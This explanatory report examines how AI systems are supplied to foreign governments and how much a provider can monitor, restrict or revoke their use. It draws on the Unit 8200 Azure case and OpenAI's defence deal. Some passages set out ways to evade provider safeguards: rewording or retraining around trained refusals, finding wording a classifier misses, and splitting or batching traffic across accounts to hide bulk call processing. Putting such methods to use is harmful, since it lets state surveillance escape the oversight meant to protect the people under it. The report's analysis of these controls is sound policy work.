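# Hosted access versus on-premise transfer in government-to-government AI deals

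## The three ways an AI system is supplied to a foreign government

Only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the strongest AI models, so most governments that want one have to get it from abroad, in one of three main ways. With API access, the government uses the model over a network through an application programming interface, which lets one program call another, while the model runs on machines controlled by the provider (the company that makes or sells the system). With a sovereign cloud, the government uses a cloud service whose data, staff or administration fall under its own jurisdiction. With on-premise transfer, it receives the software and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and runs everything on machines it owns.

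The difference matters most when the user is a police force or an intelligence service. A model that can summarise tax files can also summarise wiretaps, and a provider that objects to wiretaps on opposition politicians can intervene only if the form of supply leaves it some control over the system. API access leaves the provider the most control, which is the main argument for exporting AI as a service and keeping the weights at home.

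### What a government-to-government deal consists of

In a government-to-government AI deal, the seller is usually a company, and the two states agree to the sale or sponsor it. A complete deal has an agreement between the governments, a contract between the provider and a buyer on the receiving side (often a state-owned company), an operator who administers the machines day to day, and an agency whose staff use the system. Many deals lack one of these, most often the agreement between the governments.

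On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department (2026) announced that, under an agreement between the United States and Qatar, it would authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. The agreement therefore covers two quite different forms of supply, and it leaves the companies to write the contracts. The conditions include security requirements on physical and remote access and checks on who the customers are. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, will monitor compliance, so the monitor is part of the home government, meaning the government whose law binds the provider. The department announced no condition on what a Qatari ministry may do with a model running on the chips.

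Earlier Gulf deals were looser. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examines four of them. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company close to the government of the United Arab Emirates. An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" governs the partnership, but its parties are the two companies, and the governments only had input into the negotiations. The agreement commits the companies to security standards and safeguards against diversion of the technology. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek remedies, including financial penalties, through arbitration in London. G42 owns the data centre and Microsoft operates the cloud inside it.

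In Saudi Arabia, different projects have different operators. Amazon Web Services was to run the cloud in an "AI Zone" it was building with HUMAIN, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN was to run a separate set of Nvidia-equipped data centres by itself. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, Washington and Riyadh had announced no joint framework for either project. These were company contracts with state backing, which are often labelled "government-to-government" deals. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* defines country-level deals as agreements struck principally by American AI developers with foreign governments, and adds that close ties to Washington can put off buyers who distrust American leverage. A developer may therefore have reason to play down its own government's role, so the announcement of a deal is a poor guide to how much the state supports it.

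The agency that would end up using the machines, such as a ministry or police force, is the hardest part to see from outside, and it matters most to the question of abuse. Chavez compares the four deals by investment, operational control, investor control, US oversight and host-nation control, but has no category for this agency.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has since turned sponsorship of this kind into a standing programme. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directs the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages. The department invited public comment that autumn in the Federal Register (2025) and took proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each consortium of companies to cover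 five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications. A consortium did not need to have a buyer. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

The department designated a first group of 33 consortia on 16 November 2026 (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026). A second route, due to open on 30 November, is for groups formed for a single sale, which supply only the layers it needs.

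Designation adds a package to the list that US commercial diplomats offer to foreign buyers. It can bring introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal finance. It guarantees none of these, nor a buyer, so any sale under the programme is still a contract made by a company. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of statecraft and warn against just approving sales that companies would have made without it.

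The programme does not specify who controls the system after the sale. Applicants had to explain at a high level who would own and operate the package, but the International Trade Administration did not require the provider to remain the operator. Applicants mostly did not have to name the local firms that would deploy or maintain the system. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can serve as the model layer if an American-controlled firm handles deployment and support. Officials choosing among proposals consider national security, including the end use and end user, along with programme rules, the order's policy goals and cybersecurity. Repression by the recipient government, including the agency that uses the system, is not a separate criterion.

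Companies offer whichever form suits their business. Stan reports that Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud architecture on US infrastructure. Makers of chips and servers instead favour transferring systems to the buyer. Consensus Drift's *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports*, which reviews company comments on the programme, cites filings from two of them. The chipmaker AMD asked that foreign buyers be able to own their AI systems outright, and the server maker HPE stressed demand for controlled environments and sovereign infrastructure.

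### The forms of supply and the table of who holds what

With API access, the recipient gets little more than an account. Its software sends text over the network to the provider's machines, where the model processes it and returns an answer. A sovereign cloud moves the data, and often the machines and some of the staff, into the recipient's jurisdiction, but the provider frequently still runs the service. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports that Stanford researchers concluded such offers give countries more say over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying technology. With on-premise transfer, the recipient administers everything. If its machines are also air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, the provider cannot access them remotely.

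Deals often fall between these. A local firm may run the provider's cloud software under licence, with its own staff on its own machines. Or the provider may install part of its cloud on the recipient's site, where it runs without any link to the provider but still depends on the provider for new versions. In the reverse case, Microsoft runs its own cloud inside a data centre that G42 owns. Microsoft has also considered what Chavez describes as a "vault-within-a-vault", which would seal off the advanced chips and model weights physically and in software.

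Six things determine how much control the provider keeps: the hardware; the weights; the administrator accounts, which can start, stop and reconfigure the system; the encryption keys, which unlock protected data; the logs of who used the system and how; and the updates. The table shows the usual arrangement, though a contract can change any part of it.

| | API access | Sovereign cloud, provider operates | Sovereign cloud, local operator under licence | Disconnected cloud installation | On-premise transfer |
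|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Provider or its cloud supplier | Provider or local partner, inside the country | Local operator | Recipient, on its own site | Recipient |
| Administrator accounts | Provider | Provider, often through local staff | Local operator | Recipient or a contractor it approves | Recipient |
| Encryption keys | Provider; recipient may hold keys to stored data | Recipient or a local third party may hold them | Local operator or recipient | Recipient | Recipient |
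| Weights | Provider | Provider, on machines inside the country | Copy with the local operator | Copy on site, which the provider may have locked | Recipient |
| Logs | Provider, with some records open to the recipient | Provider, stored inside the country | Local operator | Recipient | Recipient |
| Updates | Provider installs them | Provider installs them | Provider writes them, local operator installs them | Provider delivers them, recipient installs them | Recipient decides; new versions depend on the provider |

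The location of the data centre is weaker evidence of who controls an AI system than it seems, because whoever has the administrator accounts can usually do more with the system than whoever owns the building. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a model ordinarily has to work on readable text, so a recipient that holds all the keys may still expose its data to the operator when it uses the model. Confidential computing tries to close that gap by processing data inside a sealed part of a chip that the machine's administrator cannot read.

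### An interior ministry and its intercepted calls

Suppose an interior ministry wants a language model to sort transcripts of intercepted phone calls. Telephone companies copy the calls of people under surveillance to a police unit, and speech-recognition software turns the recordings into text. This produces far more transcripts than analysts can read. The model would assign each transcript a category and an urgency level, write a two-line summary, and put the most urgent at the top of an analyst's queue.

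Many governments could defend this. The unit might be looking for kidnappers, and a model that finds the right call an hour sooner could save a life. But the same software would sort a strike committee's calls just as well. Only the list of tapped phones, which the ministry draws up without the model, and the categories in the instructions would differ. Suppose also that the contract is for organised crime and that, a year in, an official adds a category for people planning demonstrations.

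With API access, every transcript and the new category are sent to the provider's machines. In a sovereign cloud, they stay in the country, where the provider's local staff may see them. After on-premise transfer, the change happens inside the ministry, and the provider would know about it only if someone there told them.

### Monitoring, restriction and revocation

A provider could respond to the new category in several ways, which require different powers. Monitoring is the ability to learn what the recipient uses the system for. Restriction is the ability to prevent some uses while the rest of the service continues. Revocation is the ability to end use of a system that the provider has already supplied. People often call all three "control", probably because API access tends to give a provider all of them. Under other arrangements, a provider can easily have some of these powers without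 the others.

The ministry might run the model on its own machines but let the provider monitor its use through a monthly report listing the categories in use and the number of transcripts in each. If the report is honest, the provider will see the demonstrations category appear, but it can't block that category or stop the model.

A provider can restrict how a model is used even when it cannot see that use. Before delivery, it can train the model to decline requests to identify political activists, then hand it over for use on an air-gapped network. The model will decline some of those requests, without reporting them to anyone, until the ministry finds a wording that gets past the training or retrains the weights. This restriction is fairly weak because the provider cannot adjust it after delivery.

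When revocation is the provider's only control, the arrangement resembles an ordinary software licence. The program needs a new code every twelve months and stops working without one. The provider doesn't know what the ministry does with the model and cannot forbid one category of use while allowing others. It can only decline to renew the licence, which ends every use, including work on kidnapping cases.

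The distinction between the last two powers depends on whether one considers a single agency or the whole government. If the provider closes the interception unit's account but leaves the health ministry's open, the unit loses all access. The government as a whole keeps the rest of the service, so for the government this counts as restriction.

### Technical ability, legal right and willingness

A provider may be technically able to use one of these powers without being allowed to, or without ever doing so. For example, an API provider could in principle store and read every transcript the ministry sends, but the contract may forbid it to keep them, and the recipient's secrecy law may make it a crime for the provider's staff to discuss them.

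After a transfer, the provider often has contractual rights that it can't exercise. A contract can ban political surveillance and entitle the provider to inspect the system, but the ministry may still refuse access. The provider can go to court or to arbitration, as Microsoft could in London over its agreement with G42. These remedies come only after a breach, and they cover only what the agreement covers. Chavez judges that the Microsoft agreement appears to exclude G42's projects on other companies' technology, and even some on Microsoft technology that Microsoft does not operate.

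Sometimes the supplier's home government requires checks that the supplier would otherwise only have a right to make. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November, requires data centres, among others, to check their customers' ownership for ties to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is meant to stop companies from those places from training advanced models on American chips abroad. An interior ministry in another country would pass the check even if it eavesdrops on its own citizens.

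It is harder to tell from a contract whether the provider or its home government would be willing to cut off access. A provider that cuts off a ministry loses the revenue and alarms its other government customers. In its filing on the exports programme, quoted in Consensus Drift, Microsoft asked for "Clear U.S. commitments not to invoke any 'kill switch' against trusted partners", because customers worry about losing the service. The home government also has reasons to hesitate. The exports programme is partly meant to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, and a suspension over wiretaps could send the buyer to one of them. But the home government could also demand a cut-off for foreign policy reasons when the provider would rather keep the customer.

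In the ministry's case, an API provider would have the new category on its own machines from the first day. But the provider might have promised not to look, or it might have the right to look but no employee assigned to read a ministry's instructions. Without such an employee, the category would go unnoticed, just as it would on a server in the ministry's basement.

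## Monitoring: what the provider can see

A provider can find out what a customer such as an interior ministry is doing from the content that passes through the system, usage data, the account holder's identity, and what the provider's staff learn while working with the customer. Different people at the company see each of these, and the provider loses access to some sooner than others as the system moves closer to the recipient's premises.

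### Four kinds of visibility

Content is everything that goes into or comes out of the system: prompts, uploaded files, stored recordings and the model's answers. The ministry's content includes the transcripts and the instructions that list the categories. Of everything on the provider's machines, only content would directly show the new category for people planning demonstrations.

Usage data covers the number, length and timing of a customer's requests, the services they call and the data centre that handles them. The provider needs this data for billing and planning, so it collects it even from customers whose text it has promised not to read.

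Providers often have trouble telling who is behind an account. A ministry can buy through a reseller or a state IT agency, and one agency can hold many accounts under names that reveal little. If one company makes the model and another sells it, the maker may not know who the user is. The Israeli military bought OpenAI's GPT-4 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. When asked what it knew about that use, OpenAI replied only that it had no partnership with the military, which can be true even though the military bought its model through Microsoft, as +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported in January 2025.

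Staff knowledge is what the provider's employees learn on the job. A salesperson hears why the customer wants the system, an engineer helps design it, and a support technician sees the screen when something breaks. The provider benefits from this knowledge only if those employees tell someone who can act on it.

The table shows what usually survives in each form of supply.

| | API access | Sovereign cloud, provider operates | Sovereign cloud, local operator under licence | Disconnected cloud installation | On-premise transfer |
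|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Yes, unless the contract, encryption or sealed hardware prevents it | Often possible technically, within limits set by local law and key custody | Open to the local operator, not the provider | No | No |
| Usage data | Full | Full | Totals, if the fee depends on use | Capacity installed; more only if the recipient reports it | Amount bought |
| Account identity | The account holder, who may be a reseller | The account holder | The operator; perhaps not its customers | The buyer | The buyer |
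| Staff knowledge | Sales and support staff | The same, plus local administrators | Engineers who advise the operator | Engineers who install and repair it on site | Engineers who install it or train users, if the contract includes them |

Three of the rows shrink fairly steadily from left to right, but staff knowledge doesn't. A ministry that opens an account over the internet may never speak to an employee of the provider, while an air-gapped installation often brings engineers into the building for weeks. According to the leaked records behind the January report, about a third of the Israeli military's purchases of Azure storage and AI services were for air-gapped systems, and the Defence Ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of Microsoft engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. One intelligence officer described Microsoft's developers as practically part of the unit.

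### How a hosted service loses sight of content

Even when the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider may be unable to read what the customer sends, or may be able to read it only briefly.

The simplest reason a provider may be unable to review past use is that it has deleted the records. A provider that hosts a model often keeps prompts and answers for a limited period, commonly about 30 days, to investigate abuse. Large customers can often negotiate a shorter period or none. An automated classifier can still examine each request as it arrives, if the contract allows it, but without stored copies nobody can review the requests later. If a journalist asks in June about a category that the ministry used in March, the provider has only the usage data and any warnings its classifier raised at the time.

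Customer-held encryption keys protect less than buyers often expect, and how much they protect depends on where the key is used. In the most common arrangement, the customer controls the key, but the provider's storage service uses it to decrypt files on request. The customer can lock the files later, but until then the provider's systems handle readable data. If the customer instead encrypts the files before uploading them and never shares the key, the provider can't read them. This protects an archive of recordings, but it also prevents a hosted model from transcribing them. In another variant, used by European sovereign clouds, a local firm keeps the keys.

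Confidential computing is meant to cover the remaining gap, the moment of processing. The ministry's transcripts would pass through it like this:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate that lets outsiders check its signatures.
2. The provider starts a sealed virtual machine, a software computer running inside a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that stays on the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.
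3. As the virtual machine loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of its starting code and settings. Changing a single byte would change the fingerprint.
4. The ministry's computer sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed report containing the fingerprint, the random number and a public encryption key. The matching private key exists only inside the sealed machine.
5. The ministry checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It checks the random number, to rule out an old report sent again, and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it agreed to.
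6. If everything matches, the ministry encrypts the transcripts with the public key and sends them. The sealed machine decrypts them, runs the model and returns encrypted answers.

Steps 3 to 5 are called remote attestation. They let the ministry confirm from a distance which software is running, without relying on the administrator's word. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so those chips also need a sealed mode and their own signed report. The virtual machine checks that report before sending them any data.

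The protection depends on what the agreed code does. If the ministry can't inspect the software, a matching fingerprint proves only that the provider is running the same software as before, and that software might copy every prompt to a log outside the sealed area. The ministry also has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed machines by tapping the wiring between processor and memory, which requires physical access, and the provider of a hosted service has that access. A provider seems unlikely to do this secretly to a government customer, but the protection is weaker against the provider itself than against a curious administrator.

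Confidential computing could still allow some monitoring. If the ministry agreed, a classifier inside the sealed machine could send the provider only a daily count, such as the number of requests that appear to sort people by political activity. Attestation would let the provider check that the classifier was still running. However, a ministry with a copy of the classifier could search for wording the classifier misses. Under confidential computing without such a classifier, the provider can see only the size and timing of encrypted messages and the name on the account.

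### The recordings of Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a provider losing track of a government customer happened in the provider's own cloud, not on sealed chips. The customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which is similar in function to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a joint investigation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had moved recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank onto Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and from early 2022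 engineers from both organisations built a separate, customised area for the unit inside Azure. Israeli sources described the aim as storing "a million calls an hour".

According to leaked Microsoft documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on the company's servers in the Netherlands in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. The documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units bought Azure services. A later Guardian report, relayed in Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, put the surveillance programme's data at up to 8,000 terabytes. Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Others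 said it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

Most of this rests on eleven unnamed sources and unpublished documents. Microsoft denied knowing of any surveillance of civilians on its services. It said that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. After publication, the Israeli military said that Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data. That statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft had already said about its services to the Defence Ministry, and harder still with what the company found in September.

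Using internal Microsoft data, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press in February that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft (2025) responded to such reports in a statement on 15 May. It said that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no evidence that Azure or its AI services had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

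The statement also said that the reviews could not cover what customers do with Microsoft's software on their own machines, which the company called typical of on-premise software. Providers rarely admit so plainly that they lose this visibility with on-premise transfer. Microsoft said it also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which Amazon and Google supply under a contract known as Project Nimbus. These limits are real, but they don't explain what the May review missed. The recordings described in August were on Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres, where the company had more visibility than it would have had under any other form of supply.

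On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, conducted by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation, but he did not say that it was technically unable to do so (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The review still found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

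Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit or the services. According to the Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), internal data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, and the military controlled hundreds of others. The company would not explain how it would stop the same work from moving to one of those. Monitoring by account identity is weak against such a move. Microsoft could see which account had used the storage, but to recognise the same recordings under another account it would have to watch usage patterns across all the accounts or look inside the files.

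By September the unit had probably already moved the recordings. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*, citing the Guardian, reported that the unit had quickly moved its archive out of the Netherlands after the August articles, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon's cloud division nor the military responded to requests for comment. The destination is less certain than the move itself, because SiliconANGLE (2025), drawing on the same newspaper, described the move to Amazon as a plan for some of the databases. Microsoft has confirmed that the customer ended up storing the data with another provider, but named neither the customer nor the provider. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that Israeli media quoted military officials as saying that the unit had expected the cut-off, backed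 up its data and lost no operational capability.

In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about the transfer (The Irish Times, *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland*, 2025). The council submitted screenshots from whistleblowers, which it says show that the bulk transfer began on 7 August, the day after the investigation appeared, and that Microsoft raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once. The review opened eight days after the alleged start of the transfer. Microsoft answered that its customers own their data and that the transfer was the customer's choice and did not impede the investigation.

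That last claim is plausible, but only because the investigators had already ruled out reading the files. A regulator would have needed the files to establish whose calls were on European servers. If the council is right about the limits, Microsoft's systems registered the largest movement of this data as it happened, and the company responded by accommodating it. The regulator was assessing the complaint when the council's allegations became public.

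In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary was leaving after an investigation into its work with the Defence Ministry. Several of the subsidiary's governance managers had also left. One claim under investigation was that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on the report. According to the newspaper, defence units had by then moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software.

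Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out in June and reported that Covington had finished its work and that its factual findings had not changed. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* pointed out that nobody had examined what the military's data contained, and that the summary left out the departures in Israel. Journalists' sources have given an answer on how many people's calls were on the servers, and on what legal basis, but Microsoft has not.

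### What a million calls an hour looks like without the words

Microsoft's second review reached its finding from business records, which raises the question of how much a provider can work out from usage data alone. The interior ministry's system gives a way to estimate this. Suppose the ministry expands it to the scale that Unit 8200's officers talked about, one million calls an hour, each lasting three minutes with people speaking 150 words a minute:

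- 1,000,000 calls × 3 minutes × 150 words = 450 million words an hour
- At about four tokens for every three words, that is 600 million tokens an hour

Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes and that providers charge for. English typically uses four tokens for every three words, and Arabic usually needs more. Each call uses about 600 tokens, and a full day's calls use 14.4 billion.

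The provider can't read any of this, but it would see around 280 requests arriving every second, most of them short and a few very long, like phone calls. Traffic would fall at night and rise in the evening, in the country's own time zone. If the ministry also used the provider's speech recognition, the provider would bill for 50,000 hours of audio every hour, which means 50,000 conversations at any given moment. Translation requests usually specify a language, so the provider might also know that most of the speech was in a minority language.

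The total in tokens is the least informative of these figures, because very different uses can produce the same total. A national archive would reach 600 million tokens an hour by scanning a million pages of 450 words, and so would a government mail service checking a million messages an hour for fraud. If a programmer working with AI agents used ten million tokens a day, 1,440 programmers would match the ministry's daily total. The traffic patterns would differ, however. The archive's traffic would not vary with the time of day and would stop when there were no more files to scan, while the programmers would send long requests that repeat much of the same material.

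Speech traffic rules out more of the harmless explanations. A call centre holding 50,000 conversations at once, day and night, needs at least 50,000 people on the line at all times, far more than a tax office or a health service would have. A provider that saw such traffic from an interior ministry would have good reason to suspect bulk interception. A scam filter that a state telephone company runs on everyone's calls is the one harmless use that would look almost identical. It would process the same audio at the same hours, and the provider could tell the two apart only by the name on the account or by reading the text.

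Unit 8200 probably collected far fewer calls than its slogan of a million an hour. At that rate, with three-minute calls, 200 million hours of audio would accumulate in 4,000 hours, or less than six months. The unit began storing calls on Azure in 2022. If the military's whole Dutch archive in July 2025 consisted of recordings gathered over three years, with none deleted, the average would be about 150,000 calls an hour, or more than three and a half million a day. This fits the investigation's description of millions of calls. Even at this lower rate, the unit would be recording about 7,600 conversations at any moment, too many for targeted wiretaps.

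Usage data is much worse at detecting abuse on a small scale. Before the expansion, the ministry's organised-crime unit might tap 2,000 phones that make or receive 20 calls a day each. That is 40,000 calls and 24 million tokens a day, one six-hundredth of the bulk volume, and it would look no different from a busy office's usage. Adding 30 members of a strike committee would add 600 calls, a rise of 1.5 per cent. Adding the demonstrations category to the instructions might add 15 tokens to each request, or 2.5 per cent. Ordinary day-to-day variation would hide both. Yet the contract was supposed to prevent surveillance of groups like the strike committee, and this kind of abuse is probably more common than bulk surveillance, since few governments can intercept a whole population's calls.

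A careful ministry could hide bulk processing of calls from the provider. It could run speech recognition on its own machines and send only text, combine several transcripts in one request, wait until early morning to process the evening's calls, or divide the work among accounts. None is difficult, but each adds cost or delay.

Journalists who obtained this kind of data about the Israeli military ran into the same limits. The records behind the January 2025 report showed that translation made up about half of the military's average monthly consumption of Azure AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. Monthly consumption in March 2024 was 64 times the pre-war level. (Mednick and colleagues' figure of nearly 200 times comes from different records and a different baseline.) The records showed when use surged but not how each unit used the tools, so the reporters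 needed sources inside Unit 8200 to confirm that military intelligence had bought them for gathering intelligence. The translation figures alone would not have established this, because an army at war in an Arabic-speaking territory would also need a lot of translation for leaflets, checkpoints and captured papers.

### Why journalists found it first

Microsoft's explanation is privacy. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its reporting had drawn partly on people outside Microsoft, who had information the company could not access because of its commitments to customers. This is true but incomplete. Israeli officers knew what the recordings were for, and a reporter can ask them, but a cloud provider that questioned a customer's soldiers about secret work would soon lose its military customers.

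The September findings came entirely from records that Microsoft already held. Its engineers had worked with the unit daily in 2022, and the unit had told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the files were, but knew that they were audio and that the unit's own servers had run out of space. The source thought it was obvious from this what the files were. Microsoft has not confirmed this account. Its denials concern what the company as a whole knew, so they may be compatible with a few people in one office having guessed.

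If local staff had guessed, they had reasons to keep quiet. Some had served in Unit 8200. Some Microsoft staff on Israeli defence work held security clearances, and a cleared employee who describes a secret project to a compliance officer in another country may be committing a crime. Headquarters also had little commercial reason to press for details, since internal documents from 2023 valued the partnership at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered. Globes' account places the failure in the local office, which suits headquarters, and Microsoft has not published the evidence that would settle the question.

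The question investigators asked also mattered. In the May review, they looked for evidence that the technology had been used to target or harm people, which is difficult to establish from emails and invoices. The August articles contained a specific allegation about audio files, one unit and Dutch servers. Once investigators knew which storage to look at, the same kind of records gave them enough evidence to act within six weeks. Usage data therefore seems more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for detecting misuse.

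A stricter provider might have raised it anyway. An automatic alert on any defence or police account whose stored data or AI use grew tenfold would have flagged the Israeli military in the first months of the war. The same threshold would also flag a flood agency during a flood, so someone would have to ask the customer for an explanation and decide whether to believe it. The better time to question the Unit 8200 archive was 2022, when engineers were designing storage for a volume of audio that only mass interception would produce.

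The changes Microsoft announced in June 2026 mostly concern its staff. It is revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them and examining how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Employees can now report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called the "Trusted Technology Review". The company also plans to re-examine what triggers extra checks on existing customers, but it has not proposed reading any customer's content. The triggers could include a sudden jump in usage volume, though Microsoft hasn't said so.

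## Restriction: how the provider limits what the system will do

If the provider learns that the interior ministry has added a category for people planning demonstrations, it would probably rather block that use than end the contract, since the same system may be helping to find kidnappers. Providers have six methods for blocking a particular use and usually combine several.

### Six layers of restriction

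A usage policy is a public list of things customers may not do with the service. The provider writes it alone and can make it stricter or looser at any time. The policy has no technical effect, and the official who adds the category may never have read it.

A contract clause binds one customer, and neither side can change it without the other's agreement. It has the same legal force wherever the machines are, but the provider can act on a breach only after discovering it.

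The provider trains the model to refuse by collecting requests it should decline and adjusting the weights until declining becomes the likely response. Because the refusals are part of the weights, they transfer with the model. They depend heavily on wording, though, and a request such as "sort these calls by urgency" contains nothing the model was trained to decline.

The provider runs safeguards outside the model. A classifier, often a smaller model, scores each request and answer for signs of a forbidden use. The system blocks answers that score above a threshold and may save lower-scoring exchanges for staff to review. The provider can retrain the classifier or lower the threshold without changing the main model. OpenAI's business terms let it use customers' content to enforce its policies, which gives it a legal basis for this scanning.

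Service-level blocks apply to the account, regardless of the text's content. The provider can withhold a model, a feature such as speech recognition, or any volume above an agreed limit. Microsoft's partial cut-off of the Israeli Defence Ministry was one such block. A volume limit would work well against a sudden move to mass surveillance. If the provider capped the interior ministry's account at twice the organised-crime unit's normal use, processing a million calls an hour would need 300 times the permitted volume. The cap would not protect the strike committee, because monitoring its 30 phones would fit easily within the limit.

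Finally, the provider can review individual customers, asking which agency will use the system, under what law and who supervises it. The review doesn't require access to the machines, so the provider can do it before either a hosted or an on-premise sale. It can also lead the provider to loosen other restrictions. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets some cybersecurity and life-science customers apply for adjusted safeguards, subject to a check.

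| Layer | API access | Sovereign cloud | After on-premise transfer | Can the provider update it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Binds the account holder | Binds users if the operator's terms include it | Only if the licence includes it | Yes, alone |
| Contract clause | Enforceable if the provider detects a breach | The same, but a local operator may hide a breach | Enforceable in law, with breaches hard to detect | Only with the recipient's consent |
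| Trained refusals | Work | Work | Work until the recipient rewords the request or retrains the weights | By releasing a new version, which the recipient may decline after transfer |
| Provider-run safeguards | Work | Work if the provider runs the service; otherwise the local operator must run them | The recipient can leave them out | Yes, while the provider runs them |
| Service-level blocks | Work | Work if the provider holds the administrator accounts | Only features the provider left out before delivery | Yes, but not after transfer |
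| Customer review | Before and during supply | The same, perhaps through a local partner | Before delivery; afterwards it affects only new versions and support | Yes, by repeating it |

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

The clearest published claim that a provider can enforce its policy through the way it supplies a system concerns a deal with the provider's own government. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused a similar deal unless the contract banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its terms on 28 February and added to them on 2 March.

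OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It gives three reasons to expect them to hold: the models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone); OpenAI runs the safeguards itself and keeps full discretion over them; and OpenAI staff with security clearance work alongside the military. The company says this design lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers.

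Supplying a model only through the cloud limits its use in weapons somewhat, because a drone that loses its network link can't use a model in a distant data centre. It puts almost no limit on surveillance, because agencies already analyse bulk records in data centres. OpenAI's own explanations reflect this difference. It cites the cloud-only design to explain why its models cannot power autonomous weapons, but relies on its safeguards, its staff, the contract and existing law to explain why they cannot conduct mass surveillance.

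The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI had used similar language three weeks earlier in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which describes a version for unclassified work with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". Under such terms, the customer's law sets the limit. It is unclear from the excerpts OpenAI has published which side prevails if an OpenAI classifier blocks a lawful request. The company can point to its discretion over the safeguards, and the department to its right to every lawful use.

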